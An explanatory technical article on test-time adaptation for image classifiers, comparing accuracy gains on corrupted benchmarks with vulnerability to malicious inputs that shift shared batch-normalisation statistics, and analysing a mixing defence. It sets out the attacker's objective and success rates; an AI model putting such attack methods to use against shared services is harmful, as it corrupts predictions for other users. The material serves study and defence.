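# Accuracy on corrupted data versus robustness to malicious test batches in test-time adaptation

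## How test-time adaptation uses a batch of inputs

Test-time adaptation is a group of machine-learning methods that adjust a trained model during use, based only on unlabelled test inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "truck" or "frog". Engineers normally train such a network once on a large set of labelled pictures and then leave it fixed. Test-time adaptation instead changes the network a little for each batch of pictures that arrives, which makes it more accurate on noisy, blurred or foggy pictures unlike those in its training data. The gain in accuracy can be large, but the pictures in a batch may belong to different people, and someone who submits a few specially crafted ones can change the labels that everyone else receives. Defences against this attack limit how much a batch can change the network,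 which can also remove part of the accuracy gained from adaptation.

### Distribution shift and the corruption benchmarks

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of factory quality-control software, which has to work under the local lighting, and a hospital's vision system, which may receive images from a different scanner than the one that produced its training images. Retraining often doesn't solve the problem, because developers may not know in advance which scanner a hospital will use, and privacy rules may stop hospitals from sharing their images.

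To measure the effect of such shifts, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created the benchmark ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of the same images. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmarks are meant to test networks on conditions absent from their training data. For tuning, they provide four extra corruption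 types, one per group.

### Batch normalisation and its stored statistics

The simplest form of adaptation works on a component that most of these networks already contain. Inside a network, each layer turns a picture into a number of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, its activations, which measure how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the picture. A batch normalisation layer puts every channel on a common scale before the next layer receives it. For an activation $z$ in channel $c$ the output is

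$$z' = \gamma_c \cdot \frac{z - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the channel's activations, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma_c$ and the offset $\beta_c$ are parameters learned during training along with the network's other weights.

The choice that matters for adaptation is where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ come from. During training, the layer computes them from the current batch, over all $N$ pictures and all $H \times W$ positions in the grid:

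$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} z_{nhw}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}\left(z_{nhw}-\mu_c\right)^2$$

The training software also keeps a running average of these values. In ordinary use, the network applies this stored average, called the training-time statistics, to every input. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) write in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* that this has the benefit of making each prediction independent of the test batch's size and the other inputs in it.

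Corruption changes the mean and variance of a channel's activations. Noise, for example, can raise the average activation of a channel that responds to fine texture. Subtracting the training mean then no longer centres the channel, and dividing by the training standard deviation no longer gives it a variance of 1. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that all the later layers depend on both properties. Nado and colleagues recorded activations in a small network on CIFAR-10-C and found that corruption pushed them outside the range that occurred in training. The further the activations in the second-last layer had moved, the worse the network's predictions were.

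### Replacing the stored statistics: TeBN

Nado and colleagues proposed recomputing $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ from each test batch and using the results in place of the stored values. Later papers call this method test-time batch normalisation (TeBN). It needs no labels or retraining, only a one-line change to the code.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a single channel has a training-time mean of 0 and variance of 1, a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, and ignore $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that a corruption shifts the activations of benign inputs to a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. With training-time statistics, the layer computes $(z-0)/1 = z$, so its output has a mean of 1, although the later layers were trained on a mean of 0. If the next step passes on only positive values, as is common, it now passes 84% of the activations instead of 50%. With batch statistics, the layer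 computes roughly $(z-1)/1$, which removes the shift and returns the share of positive values to about 50%.

The correction depends on how accurately the batch estimates the mean. In the example, the average of 200 independent activations has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07, which is small compared with the offset of 1 that it removes. This is consistent with what Nado and colleagues found on real networks: a batch of 100 images gave strong results, and larger batches added little.

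*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) tested a 26-layer network on images at the highest corruption severity, level 5. TeBN lowered the network's error rate from 40.8% without adaptation to 17.3% on CIFAR-10-C, and from 67.2% to 42.6% on CIFAR-100-C.

Batch statistics can also lower accuracy. Nado and colleagues found that switching to them reduced accuracy from 62.02% to 58.32% on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet and without added corruption. The stored values still described this data well, so the switch replaced a good estimate with a rougher one. TeBN also did worse than stored statistics on a network trained with 300 million additional images, possibly because many of those images already resembled the corrupted ones. TeBN kept an advantage when a batch mixed up to 19 kinds of corruption, although the mixture did affect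 it. The method works best when the whole batch has undergone the same shift, as is usually the case in the benchmarks.

### Adjusting scale and offset as well: TENT

Wang and colleagues went a step further with a method called TENT, short for "test entropy". TENT uses batch statistics as TeBN does, and it also adjusts the scale $\gamma_c$ and offset $\beta_c$ of every normalisation layer. Since there are no labels to learn from, it relies on the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each class $c$ a probability $p_c$, and the entropy of the prediction is

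$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is high when the probability is spread across the classes and zero when one class has all of it. With two classes and natural logarithms, a prediction of 50% and 50% has an entropy of 0.69, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Minimising entropy therefore makes the predictions more confident.

For each batch, TENT runs as follows. The network computes the batch statistics layer by layer and produces its predictions. The method then averages the entropy over the batch, works out how that average would change with each scale and offset, and moves these parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it:

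$$\gamma_c \leftarrow \gamma_c - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma_c}, \qquad \beta_c \leftarrow \beta_c - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta_c}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The method updates only the scales and offsets, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, the result never improved on the unadapted network. The method needs a batch because a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most probable. This solution is harder to reach when many predictions share the same parameters.

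It isn't obvious that more confidence should mean more accuracy, and Wang and colleagues argue for the link empirically. On CIFAR-100-C, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and heavier corruption raised both the entropy and the loss (the penalty for wrong answers). But across the 75 corruptions, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in loss was only 0.22. And when a network trained on handwritten digits was applied to photographs of house numbers, TENT raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

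TENT lowers error on the corruption benchmarks. At severity 5, its error was 14.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 37.3% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, its error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for TeBN. But most of the improvement over the unadapted network comes from the batch statistics, which account for 23.5 of the 26.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C.

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) ran TENT and four related methods with training-time statistics, so that only the scales and offsets could adapt. Accuracy dropped by roughly 15% to 50%. The invented channel suggests that the gradient steps are too small to replace the batch statistics and can only make fine adjustments on top of them. $\beta_c$ would have to move by a full unit to cancel the residual offset of 1, but Wu and colleagues' optimiser moves a parameter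 by about 0.001 per step, and CIFAR-10-C has only 50 batches of 200 pictures for each corruption type.

Entropy minimisation has since become a common starting point, and the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) lists later methods that refine it. Many of them, like TENT, rely on batch statistics.

### One input's prediction depends on the others

With training-time statistics, the label for a picture depends on that picture alone, but with TeBN it also depends on the rest of the batch. In the invented channel, suppose the batch contributes $n$ activations and one of them increases by $\Delta$. The batch mean then rises by $\Delta/n$, which lowers the layer's output for every other activation by about $\Delta/n$, even though those inputs are the same. The variance also changes, which alters the spread of the outputs. The same thing happens at each normalisation layer. Among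 ordinary pictures these influences are small and largely cancel out, but Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose malicious inputs whose influences add up.

TENT adds a second way for inputs to affect predictions on other inputs, because every input in the batch contributes to the gradient that changes the shared scales and offsets. Wang and colleagues' default version predicts before updating, so the update affects only later batches. Wu and colleagues update before predicting, so the update also affects predictions on the current batch. In both versions, the change stays in the network.

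Nado and colleagues tried to stop predictions from depending on other inputs in the same batch. They computed statistics from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for the later batches, with only a marginal loss. But the experimenters knew when the corruption changed, which an operator usually would not. The scheme also makes all later predictions for a corruption depend on the inputs in its first batch.

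### Measuring accuracy and robustness

Two quantities are therefore in tension. The first is corruption accuracy, the share of benign corrupted inputs that the model labels correctly when there is no attack. A benign input comes from someone other than the attacker and has not been tampered with. Many papers instead report the error rate, which is 100% minus the accuracy. Results on ImageNet-C are often given as mean corruption error, which divides a network's errors by those of an early network, AlexNet. Nado and colleagues' figure of 60.28% means that their network made about 60% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it mislabelled 60% of the images.

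The second quantity is robustness to malicious inputs, which concerns the worst that an attacker can do. Corruption accuracy, by contrast, is an average over conditions that nobody chose in order to cause mistakes. The attacker here controls only some of the other images in the batch and leaves the victim's image unchanged, whereas in the usual research on adversarial examples the attacker alters the image that the network mislabels.

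The measure of robustness depends on the attacker's aim. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one chosen benign input to receive one chosen wrong label. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce exactly that label:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\left[f_t(x_t^{\text{target}}) = y_t^{\text{target}}\right]$$

Here $f_t$ is the model after it has adapted to batch $t$, and the bracket equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Wu and colleagues treat each batch as one attempt, for a total of 750 attempts on each CIFAR benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C. The rate can be above zero even without an attack, because a model sometimes makes the desired mistake anyway. With ten classes and an error rate of 15%, a randomly chosen wrong label would be predicted in slightly under 2% of cases.

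An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error rate on all benign inputs, and that error rate measures the attack's success. It is hard to interpret without the error rate before the attack, since a model that mislabels half of ImageNet-C under attack may have mislabelled nearly as much already.

Severity complicates comparisons between papers. Wu and colleagues ran most of their experiments at severity 3, while Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, worked at severity 5. Both used batches of 200 and networks of the same depth, yet their error rates for TeBN without any attack are well apart:

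| | Severity | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3 | 10.73% | 34.52% | 47.79% |
| Park and colleagues | 5 | 14.92% | 40.08% | 66.62% |

Wu and colleagues found that the attack success rate also rises with corruption severity, which they attribute to the adapted models being less sure of their predictions. The benefit of adaptation seems to grow with severity too. Wu and colleagues report gains of a little over 5 points on CIFAR-10-C at severity 3, far below the 23.5 points that Wang and colleagues obtained from TeBN at severity 5. A defence that restricts adaptation therefore has more accuracy to lose at severity 5, where the attack is also more effective. If one paper reports a lower attack success rate at severity 3 than another reports at severity 5, the difference is not evidence that the first paper's defence is better.

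## How malicious inputs change the predictions for other users' inputs

In 2023, Wu and colleagues presented the Distribution Invading Attack, which uses the link between inputs in a batch to change the predictions for other users' inputs. They knew of no earlier study of this weakness.

### The shared batch and the attacker's knowledge

The attack requires a model that pools inputs from several sources. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes such a model as a shared service that adapts to each batch and then returns predictions for everything in it. The attacker can be an ordinary user of the service, as long as some malicious inputs are in the same batch as the victim's.

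In older attacks on machine learning, the attacker alters users' pictures (ordinary adversarial examples) or adds altered examples to the training set (data poisoning). An operator can guard against these attacks by protecting the pictures and the training data, but neither precaution stops someone from submitting their own inputs.

In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters just before the batch arrives. The attacker can also read the other inputs in the batch, perhaps with the help of a malicious insider, but can't change them. An indiscriminate attack also uses the correct labels of those inputs. The attacker has no access to the training data and doesn't need to know which adaptation method the operator has chosen. Malicious images may contain any valid pixel values, so they can look like random noise.

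Besides targeted and indiscriminate attacks, Wu and colleagues define a stealthy targeted attack. The attacker tries to give one benign input a chosen wrong label while keeping the predictions for the other benign inputs correct, so that the operator is less likely to notice.

### How malicious inputs shift the batch statistics

The hypothetical channel from the previous section shows how the attack can work through the batch statistics. The benign activations have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and TeBN moves their average to 0. Suppose now that an attacker controls 40 of the 200 inputs, and that each of these produces an activation of −9. The batch mean becomes

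$$\mu = \frac{160 \times 1 + 40 \times (-9)}{200} = -1$$

The variance is the average squared activation minus the square of the mean. The squared activations average 2 for benign inputs and 81 for malicious ones, so

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{160 \times 2 + 40 \times 81}{200} - (-1)^2 = 16.8$$

A benign activation of 1 now normalises to $(1+1)/\sqrt{16.8}$, or about 0.49, instead of 0. The standard deviation of the benign outputs also falls from 1 to 0.24. If the next step passes on only positive values, it passes about 98% of the benign activations, compared with 50% for a clean batch and 84% with training-time statistics. On this channel, the attacked model therefore does worse than one that never adapted.

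More extreme activations would gain the attacker very little, because they would move the mean further but also increase the standard deviation by which the layer divides. If a share $p$ of the batch is malicious, the average benign output can't rise above $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 for a share of 20% and 0.23 for a share of 5%. In this example, the limit depends on the malicious share, regardless of the batch size.

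Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They kept the malicious share at 10% and varied the batch size from 10 to 200. On CIFAR-10-C, the success rate of targeted attacks on TeBN stayed between 55% and 61%. Batch size mattered more on CIFAR-100-C, where the success rate was 75% with batches of 10 and 94% with batches of 200. A batch of 10 contains only one malicious image, but on ImageNet-C that was enough for the attack to succeed in every trial.

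A shift of half a unit in one channel would rarely change a label. But the 26-layer network that Wu and colleagues used has 28 batch normalisation layers, each with many channels, and the attacker can look for inputs that shift many channels in favour of the wrong label. They also compared the batch statistics of a 50-layer network with and without an attack. The statistics changed little in most of the 53 normalisation layers but a lot in the last few, especially the 52nd. One of their defences therefore uses training-time statistics in the last layers.

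Park and colleagues saw a matching pattern in the activations of the inputs themselves. In the early layers, malicious pictures were hard to tell apart from benign ones because they differed from ordinary pictures only by faint noise. In the deeper layers, their activations became outliers, like the activations of −9 in the hypothetical channel.

### The attacker's objective

For a targeted attack, Wu and colleagues state the attacker's problem as a minimisation. With the notation slightly simplified, it is

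$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(f\big(x^{\text{target}};\ \theta^*(X_{\text{mal}} \cup X_{\text{ben}})\big),\ y^{\text{target}}\Big)$$

Here $X_{\text{mal}}$ and $X_{\text{ben}}$ are the malicious and benign inputs in the batch, and $\theta^*$ is the model's parameters and statistics after it has adapted to both. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the adapted model $f$ assigns high probability to the attacker's label $y^{\text{target}}$ for the victim's input $x^{\text{target}}$. The attacker can change only $X_{\text{mal}}$. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker instead maximises the loss on all benign inputs, measured against their correct labels.

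The problem is solvable because a continuous chain of calculations connects the malicious pixels to the victim's prediction. The pixels determine the malicious inputs' activations, which affect the batch mean and variance. The model uses that mean and variance to normalise the victim's activations, which determine the label probabilities. An attacker who knows the model can therefore calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect those probabilities. Researchers use the same kind of calculation to craft ordinary adversarial examples.

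One input can affect the predictions for others through two parts of the adapted model $\theta^*$: the batch statistics and, in methods such as TENT, the updated scales and offsets. In most of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker ignored the update and targeted only the statistics, so the attacker doesn't need to know the adaptation method. Including the update took about ten times as much computing time and usually changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. The small size of the update may explain this. In the hypothetical channel, one update moves an offset by about 0.001, whereas the malicious statistics move the average benign output by 0.49.

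### Results of targeted attacks

Wu and colleagues attacked six adaptation methods: TeBN, TENT and four pseudo-label methods, which train the network on its own predictions as if these were correct labels. They ran 750 trials on each CIFAR benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C, all at severity 3 with batches of 200. In each trial, they chose the victim and the wrong label at random. The table gives the attack success rates.

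| Benchmark | Malicious inputs out of 200 | TeBN | Range of the other five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2–25.3% |
| | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7–49.5% |
| | 40 | 92.8% | 82.9–86.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8% | 26.1–32.1% |
| | 20 | 93.7% | 71.6–87.3% |
| | 40 | 100% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 57.9–75.7% |
| | 10 | 99.5% | 92.8–98.7% |
| | 20 | 100% | 100% |

Judging by TeBN's error rates, chance mistakes alone would give an attack success rate of only about 1% on CIFAR-10-C and 0.05% on ImageNet-C, so the malicious inputs cause almost all of the successes.

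The number of malicious inputs an attacker needs varies widely between benchmarks. Ten are nearly always enough on ImageNet-C but succeed only about a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10-C. Picture size may explain part of the difference, since ImageNet pictures have about 49 times as many pixel values for the attacker to change. It can't explain all of it, because CIFAR-100-C is also easier to attack than CIFAR-10-C, with pictures of the same size and a network of the same depth. CIFAR-100-C has more classes and a higher error rate, so its predictions are probably less certain and easier to overturn. The results for single corruption types fit this explanation. With five malicious inputs on ImageNet-C, the attack on TeBN succeeded in every trial with defocus blur but in only 48% with brightness changes, the corruption on which models are most accurate. These figures are rough, since each type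 had only 25 trials.

TeBN was generally the easiest method to attack. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the attack ignoring the other methods' parameter updates, but their own comparison casts doubt on that explanation. With 40 malicious inputs on CIFAR-10-C, the attack on TENT succeeded in 83.9% of trials when it ignored the update and in 82.8% when it accounted for it. Another possible explanation is that TENT and the pseudo-label methods make the network more confident over successive batches, so its predictions are harder to change. Larger updates did weaken the attack when there were few malicious inputs. With five on ImageNet-C, increasing the learning rate fivefold cut the success rate against TENT from 75.7% to 52.0%. The higher learning rate also lowered corruption accuracy by about 4 points on average, and it did not protect against 20 malicious inputs.

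Wu and colleagues first suspected that networks with more batch normalisation layers are easier to attack. With 40 malicious inputs on CIFAR-10-C, the success rate against TeBN was 79% on VGG-19, which has 16 such layers, and 94% on a wide residual network with 25. But with 10 malicious inputs, the rate was higher on VGG-19 (42%) than on the wide residual network (16%). They then limited the hypothesis to attacks with enough malicious inputs. The networks differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of layers.

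When Park and colleagues repeated the attack on TeBN at severity 5, it succeeded 83.9% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and 91.8% on CIFAR-100-C with 40 malicious inputs, and 97.8% on ImageNet-C with 20. These rates are slightly lower than the original ones, although the attack usually becomes more effective as severity rises. The reason may be that Park and colleagues used fewer optimisation steps. They mention 100, while Wu and colleagues used 500. The rates are still high, so the vulnerability doesn't depend on one group's trained models or on medium severity.

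### Results of indiscriminate and stealthy attacks

An indiscriminate attack has to disturb many predictions at once. Wu and colleagues found that 40 malicious inputs raised TeBN's error on benign inputs from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C, and from 34.5% to 58.4% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious inputs raised it from 47.8% to 79.0%.

Without adaptation, the same network mislabelled 60.2% of the ImageNet-C pictures, about 12 points more than with TeBN and no malicious inputs. Five malicious inputs, or 2.5% of the batch, removed most of that benefit by raising the error to 57.4%. Ten raised it to 67.2%, so users would have received better predictions from a model that didn't adapt.

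At severity 5, Park and colleagues found a smaller increase in TeBN's error on ImageNet-C, from 66.6% to 81.5%, also with 20 malicious inputs. The error under attack is similar in both studies, so the increase is smaller mainly because TeBN already made more mistakes before the attack.

A targeted attack can also cause mistakes on other benign inputs, which might reveal the attack. In the stealthy version, the attacker adds a second term to the objective that penalises such mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested it against TeBN on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious inputs. With a suitable weight on the second term, accuracy on the other benign inputs fell by only about 2 points, while the targeted attack still succeeded in more than 75% of trials.

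### Attackers with less freedom or knowledge

An operator might reject images that look like random noise, so Wu and colleagues also tested malicious inputs that resemble ordinary ones. In one test on ImageNet-C, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is almost invisible. This limit meant the attack needed more malicious inputs, but it still succeeded nearly every time with 32. In another test, the attacker hid the changes in artificial snow or fog and mixed these images with benign ones that had the same corruption. With 20 malicious inputs, targeted attacks on TeBN succeeded in 64% of trials with snow and 84% with fog. Manual inspection is therefore a weak safeguard, especially when the benign inputs are also corrupted.

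The assumption that the attacker can read everyone else's inputs is less plausible for a real service. Wu and colleagues relaxed it in two steps. First, they hid the benign inputs from the attacker, who instead planned the attack with pictures from the training set, adding noise similar to the victim's. Second, they assigned inputs to batches at random, so the attacker didn't know which batch would contain the victim or how many malicious inputs would be in it. The attacker therefore made all the malicious inputs identical and spread them across the whole test set. The table shows the success rates on ImageNet-C pictures with Gaussian noise. In the random-batch rows, the number of malicious inputs is an average per batch.

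| Malicious inputs out of 200 | Attacker's situation | TeBN | Lowest of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Can read benign inputs | 92% | 52% |
| | Cannot read them | 64% | 28% |
| | Cannot read them, random batches | 60% | 28% |
| 10 | Can read benign inputs | 100% | 96% |
| | Cannot read them | 100% | 84% |
| | Cannot read them, random batches | 100% | 80% |

Reading the benign inputs helps the attacker a lot with five malicious inputs but much less with ten. With 20, every version of the attack succeeded in every trial. Each percentage comes from only 25 trials because this subset contains only 5,000 pictures, so the gap between 64% and 60% is a single trial and isn't reliable evidence about the effect of random batches.

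The tests also leave the attacker with considerable advantages. The attacker still knows the current model, the victim's picture and the type of corruption, and the substitute pictures come from training data that the attacker could not access in the main experiments. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that overly strong assumptions about the attacker may exaggerate the risk, and later attacks rely on fewer such assumptions.

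### Attacks through parameter updates

The main attack targets the batch statistics, so its results give little evidence of how dangerous the parameter updates are on their own. A sustained attack should show their effect, since changes to the scales and offsets stay in the network. Park and colleagues compared one-off and sustained indiscriminate attacks on CIFAR-10-C. TENT's error was 28.1% under the one-off attack and 35.7% under the sustained one. But TeBN's error also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%, although TeBN carries nothing over from one batch to the next. Some other difference between the two set-ups must explain TeBN's rise, so accumulated updates can account for only about 3 of the 7.6 points by which TENT's error rose.

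A network without batch normalisation allows a clearer test. Group normalisation, for example, computes the mean and variance within each image, so other users' inputs can't affect them. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) recommends such layers for test-time adaptation because it found them more stable than batch normalisation. With these layers, malicious inputs can't change the predictions for other users' inputs through the normalisation statistics, but they can still do so through the updates to the model.

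Wu and colleagues examined this case with Test-Time Training, a method that Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. The method gives the network a second task that needs no human labels. It rotates each incoming picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to recognise the angle. This training adapts the layers that the two tasks share to the new data.

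Wu and colleagues attacked this method simply by inserting pictures that were already upside down. When the method leaves such a picture unturned, it labels the angle as 0 degrees, although the picture looks rotated by 180. The network then learns from wrong labels, and the effect spreads to the shared layers. With 10 malicious inputs in 200, the error rate on benign inputs rose from 14.5% to 18.8%. It reached 21.0% with 20 and 25.4% with 40.

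The paper gives the dataset as CIFAR-10-C in the text but as ImageNet-C in the table's caption. The results of Sun and colleagues show that the text is right. Their method's error averages 14.9% across the CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 3, close to the 14.5% that Wu and colleagues report without an attack. On ImageNet, the method's error is about 31% even for uncorrupted images.

When Sun and colleagues trained the network on both tasks and then kept it fixed, its error at severity 3 averaged 21.8%. Twenty upside-down pictures therefore cancel nearly all the benefit of adaptation, and forty make the adapted network worse than the fixed one. An attacker who optimised the malicious pictures could probably do more damage. However, this attack depends on the rotation task, so it doesn't show how much malicious inputs could harm a network with group normalisation that adapts by minimising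 entropy, as TENT does.

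## Mixing training-time statistics into the batch statistics

Malicious inputs can change a batch's mean and variance but not the training-time statistics, which the network stored before the attack. Wu and colleagues proposed a defence that normalises each batch with a weighted average of the batch and training-time statistics. Giving the batch statistics less weight limits an attacker's influence, but it also limits the network's ability to adapt to a corruption. The attack that Nguyen and Nguyen published in 2026 also works through shared batch statistics.

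For each channel $c$, the defence uses the mixed statistics

$$\bar{\mu}_c = \tau\,\mu_c^{\text{train}} + (1-\tau)\,\mu_c^{\text{batch}}, \qquad \bar{\sigma}_c^2 = \tau\,\big(\sigma_c^{\text{train}}\big)^2 + (1-\tau)\,\big(\sigma_c^{\text{batch}}\big)^2$$

The mixing weight $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every channel. A weight of 0 gives TeBN, and a weight of 1 gives the ordinary network without adaptation.

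In Wu and colleagues' formula, given above, a weight of 0 ignores the training-time statistics and a weight of 1 ignores the batch. Their text states the reverse, but their results agree with the formula. At $\tau = 1$, the network labels 39.83% of ImageNet-C images correctly, which matches its error rate of 60.2% without adaptation. This matters when using their recommended weight of 0.6, which gives 60% of the weight to the training-time statistics.

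### Earlier uses of mixing

Mixing is older than the attack. Schneider and colleagues used it in 2020 because a mean computed from only a few pictures is a poor estimate of the mean for the corruption as a whole. They used the training-time statistics to steady the estimate, with a weight that depends on the batch size $n$:

$$\tau = \frac{N}{N+n}$$

They call $N$ a pseudo sample size, because the training-time statistics count as much as $N$ extra pictures in the batch. With $N = 16$, the training-time statistics have a weight of 0.94 for a single picture, 0.67 for a batch of 8 and 0.07 for a batch of 200. For batches of fewer than 32 pictures, they suggest an $N$ between 8 and 128.

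The table gives the mean corruption error of their 50-layer network on ImageNet-C. Without adaptation, the error was 76.7%. The last column uses $N = 1$, so the training-time statistics have little weight except in the smallest batch.

| Pictures in the batch | Best $N$ | Resulting $\tau$ | Error with the best $N$ | Error with $N = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.94 | 71.39% | 117.76% |
| 8 | 32 | 0.80 | 65.02% | 71.56% |
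| 32 | 64 | 0.67 | 62.21% | 64.51% |
| 64 | 128 | 0.67 | 61.68% | 63.33% |

With a suitable weight, the network benefits from adapting to even a single image. The advantage of a suitable weight shrinks as batches grow but doesn't disappear. With a batch of 128 images, the error was 61.56% for $N = 128$ and 62.78% for $N = 1$.

The form of the rule follows from a short calculation. Let $\delta$ be the natural shift, which is the difference between a channel's true mean on the corrupted data and its training-time mean. Let $\sigma^2$ be the channel's variance on the corrupted data. Mixing leaves a share $\tau$ of the natural shift uncorrected. It also lets through a share $1-\tau$ of the random error in the batch mean, which has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. In the error model of Schneider and colleagues, the part that concerns the mean is therefore

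$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{\mu} - \mu^{\text{test}})^2\big] = \tau^2\delta^2 + (1-\tau)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

This expression is smallest when $\tau = N/(N+n)$ with $N = \sigma^2/\delta^2$. The best $N$ is therefore small if the corruption shifts the channel a lot and large if it barely shifts it. The calculation treats each channel in isolation from the rest of the network, so it is only a rough guide. For example, it predicts that the best $N$ doesn't depend on the batch size, but in the table it rises from 16 to 128. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (Kimura, 2025) also derives a weight that minimises the squared error, using a theory that accounts for skewed activations.

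*Test-time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (You, Li and Zhao, 2021) proposed mixing because TeBN could do worse than the unadapted network even with batches of 200. The paper attributes this mainly to the network having learned its weights together with the training-time statistics, so that replacing those statistics disturbs the features that separate one class from another. Wu and colleagues give a different reason, writing that mixing was meant to stabilise small batches in both earlier papers.

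The evidence comes from tests in which a network trains on several styles or collections of pictures and then labels pictures from another. On the benchmark PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the unadapted network was 85.3% accurate. TeBN lowered this to 83.7%, but mixing with a weight of 0.9 raised it to 87.9%. On Office-Home, the accuracies were 66.5% without adaptation, 63.9% with TeBN and 68.4% with mixing.

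You et al. used a weight of 0.9 for all their tests of this kind, and 0.7 for segmentation (labelling each pixel in an image). They also averaged the standard deviations rather than the variances. The two methods give the same result when the batch and the training data have the same spread, but different results when an attacker inflates the batch's spread.

Neither paper covers attackers. Schneider and colleagues advise trying $N = 0$, or no mixing, when 100 or more pictures are available, because random error shrinks as the batch grows. But an attacker's influence on the mean depends on the share of the batch that is malicious, not on the batch's size. An operator with batches of 200 may therefore want a high mixing weight for security even if the random error is negligible.

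### The trade-off for the mean

The same approach shows what mixing does to an attack. Suppose that malicious inputs displace the batch mean by an amount $A$ in the direction opposite to the natural shift $\delta$. The batch mean is then $\mu^{\text{train}} + \delta - A$, and the mixed mean is $\mu^{\text{train}} + (1-\tau)(\delta - A)$. Benign activations have a mean of $\mu^{\text{train}} + \delta$. If the batch is large enough to ignore random error, subtracting the mixed mean leaves them with an offset of

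$$\delta - (1-\tau)(\delta - A) = \tau\delta + (1-\tau)A$$

The term $\tau\delta$ is the part of the corruption's effect that the network no longer corrects, and it is present even without an attack. The term $(1-\tau)A$ is what remains of the attack. The worst case for users is an attack that pushes the mean in the opposite direction to the natural shift, because the two terms would partly cancel if the directions matched.

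The worst-case offset can be written as $A - \tau(A - \delta)$, which falls as $\tau$ rises only if $A$ is larger than $\delta$. Mixing therefore helps against an attack that shifts the mean by more than the corruption did. If the attack is weaker than that, mixing increases the offset, because the correction it loses is larger than the interference it removes.

In the hypothetical channel from the earlier sections, the natural shift is 1, and the 40 malicious inputs move the batch mean by 2, from 1 to −1. The table compares that attack with a weaker one that moves the mean by 0.5.

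| Mixing weight $\tau$ | Offset without an attack | Offset with a displacement of 2 | Offset with a displacement of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.6 on the training-time statistics, mixing reduces the offset under the strong attack from 2 to 1.4 but creates an offset of 0.6 when there is no attack. If the next step passes on only positive values, mixing lowers the share of benign activations passed under the strong attack from 98% to 92% and raises it from 50% to 73% when there is no attack. A network that never adapts passes 84% in both cases.

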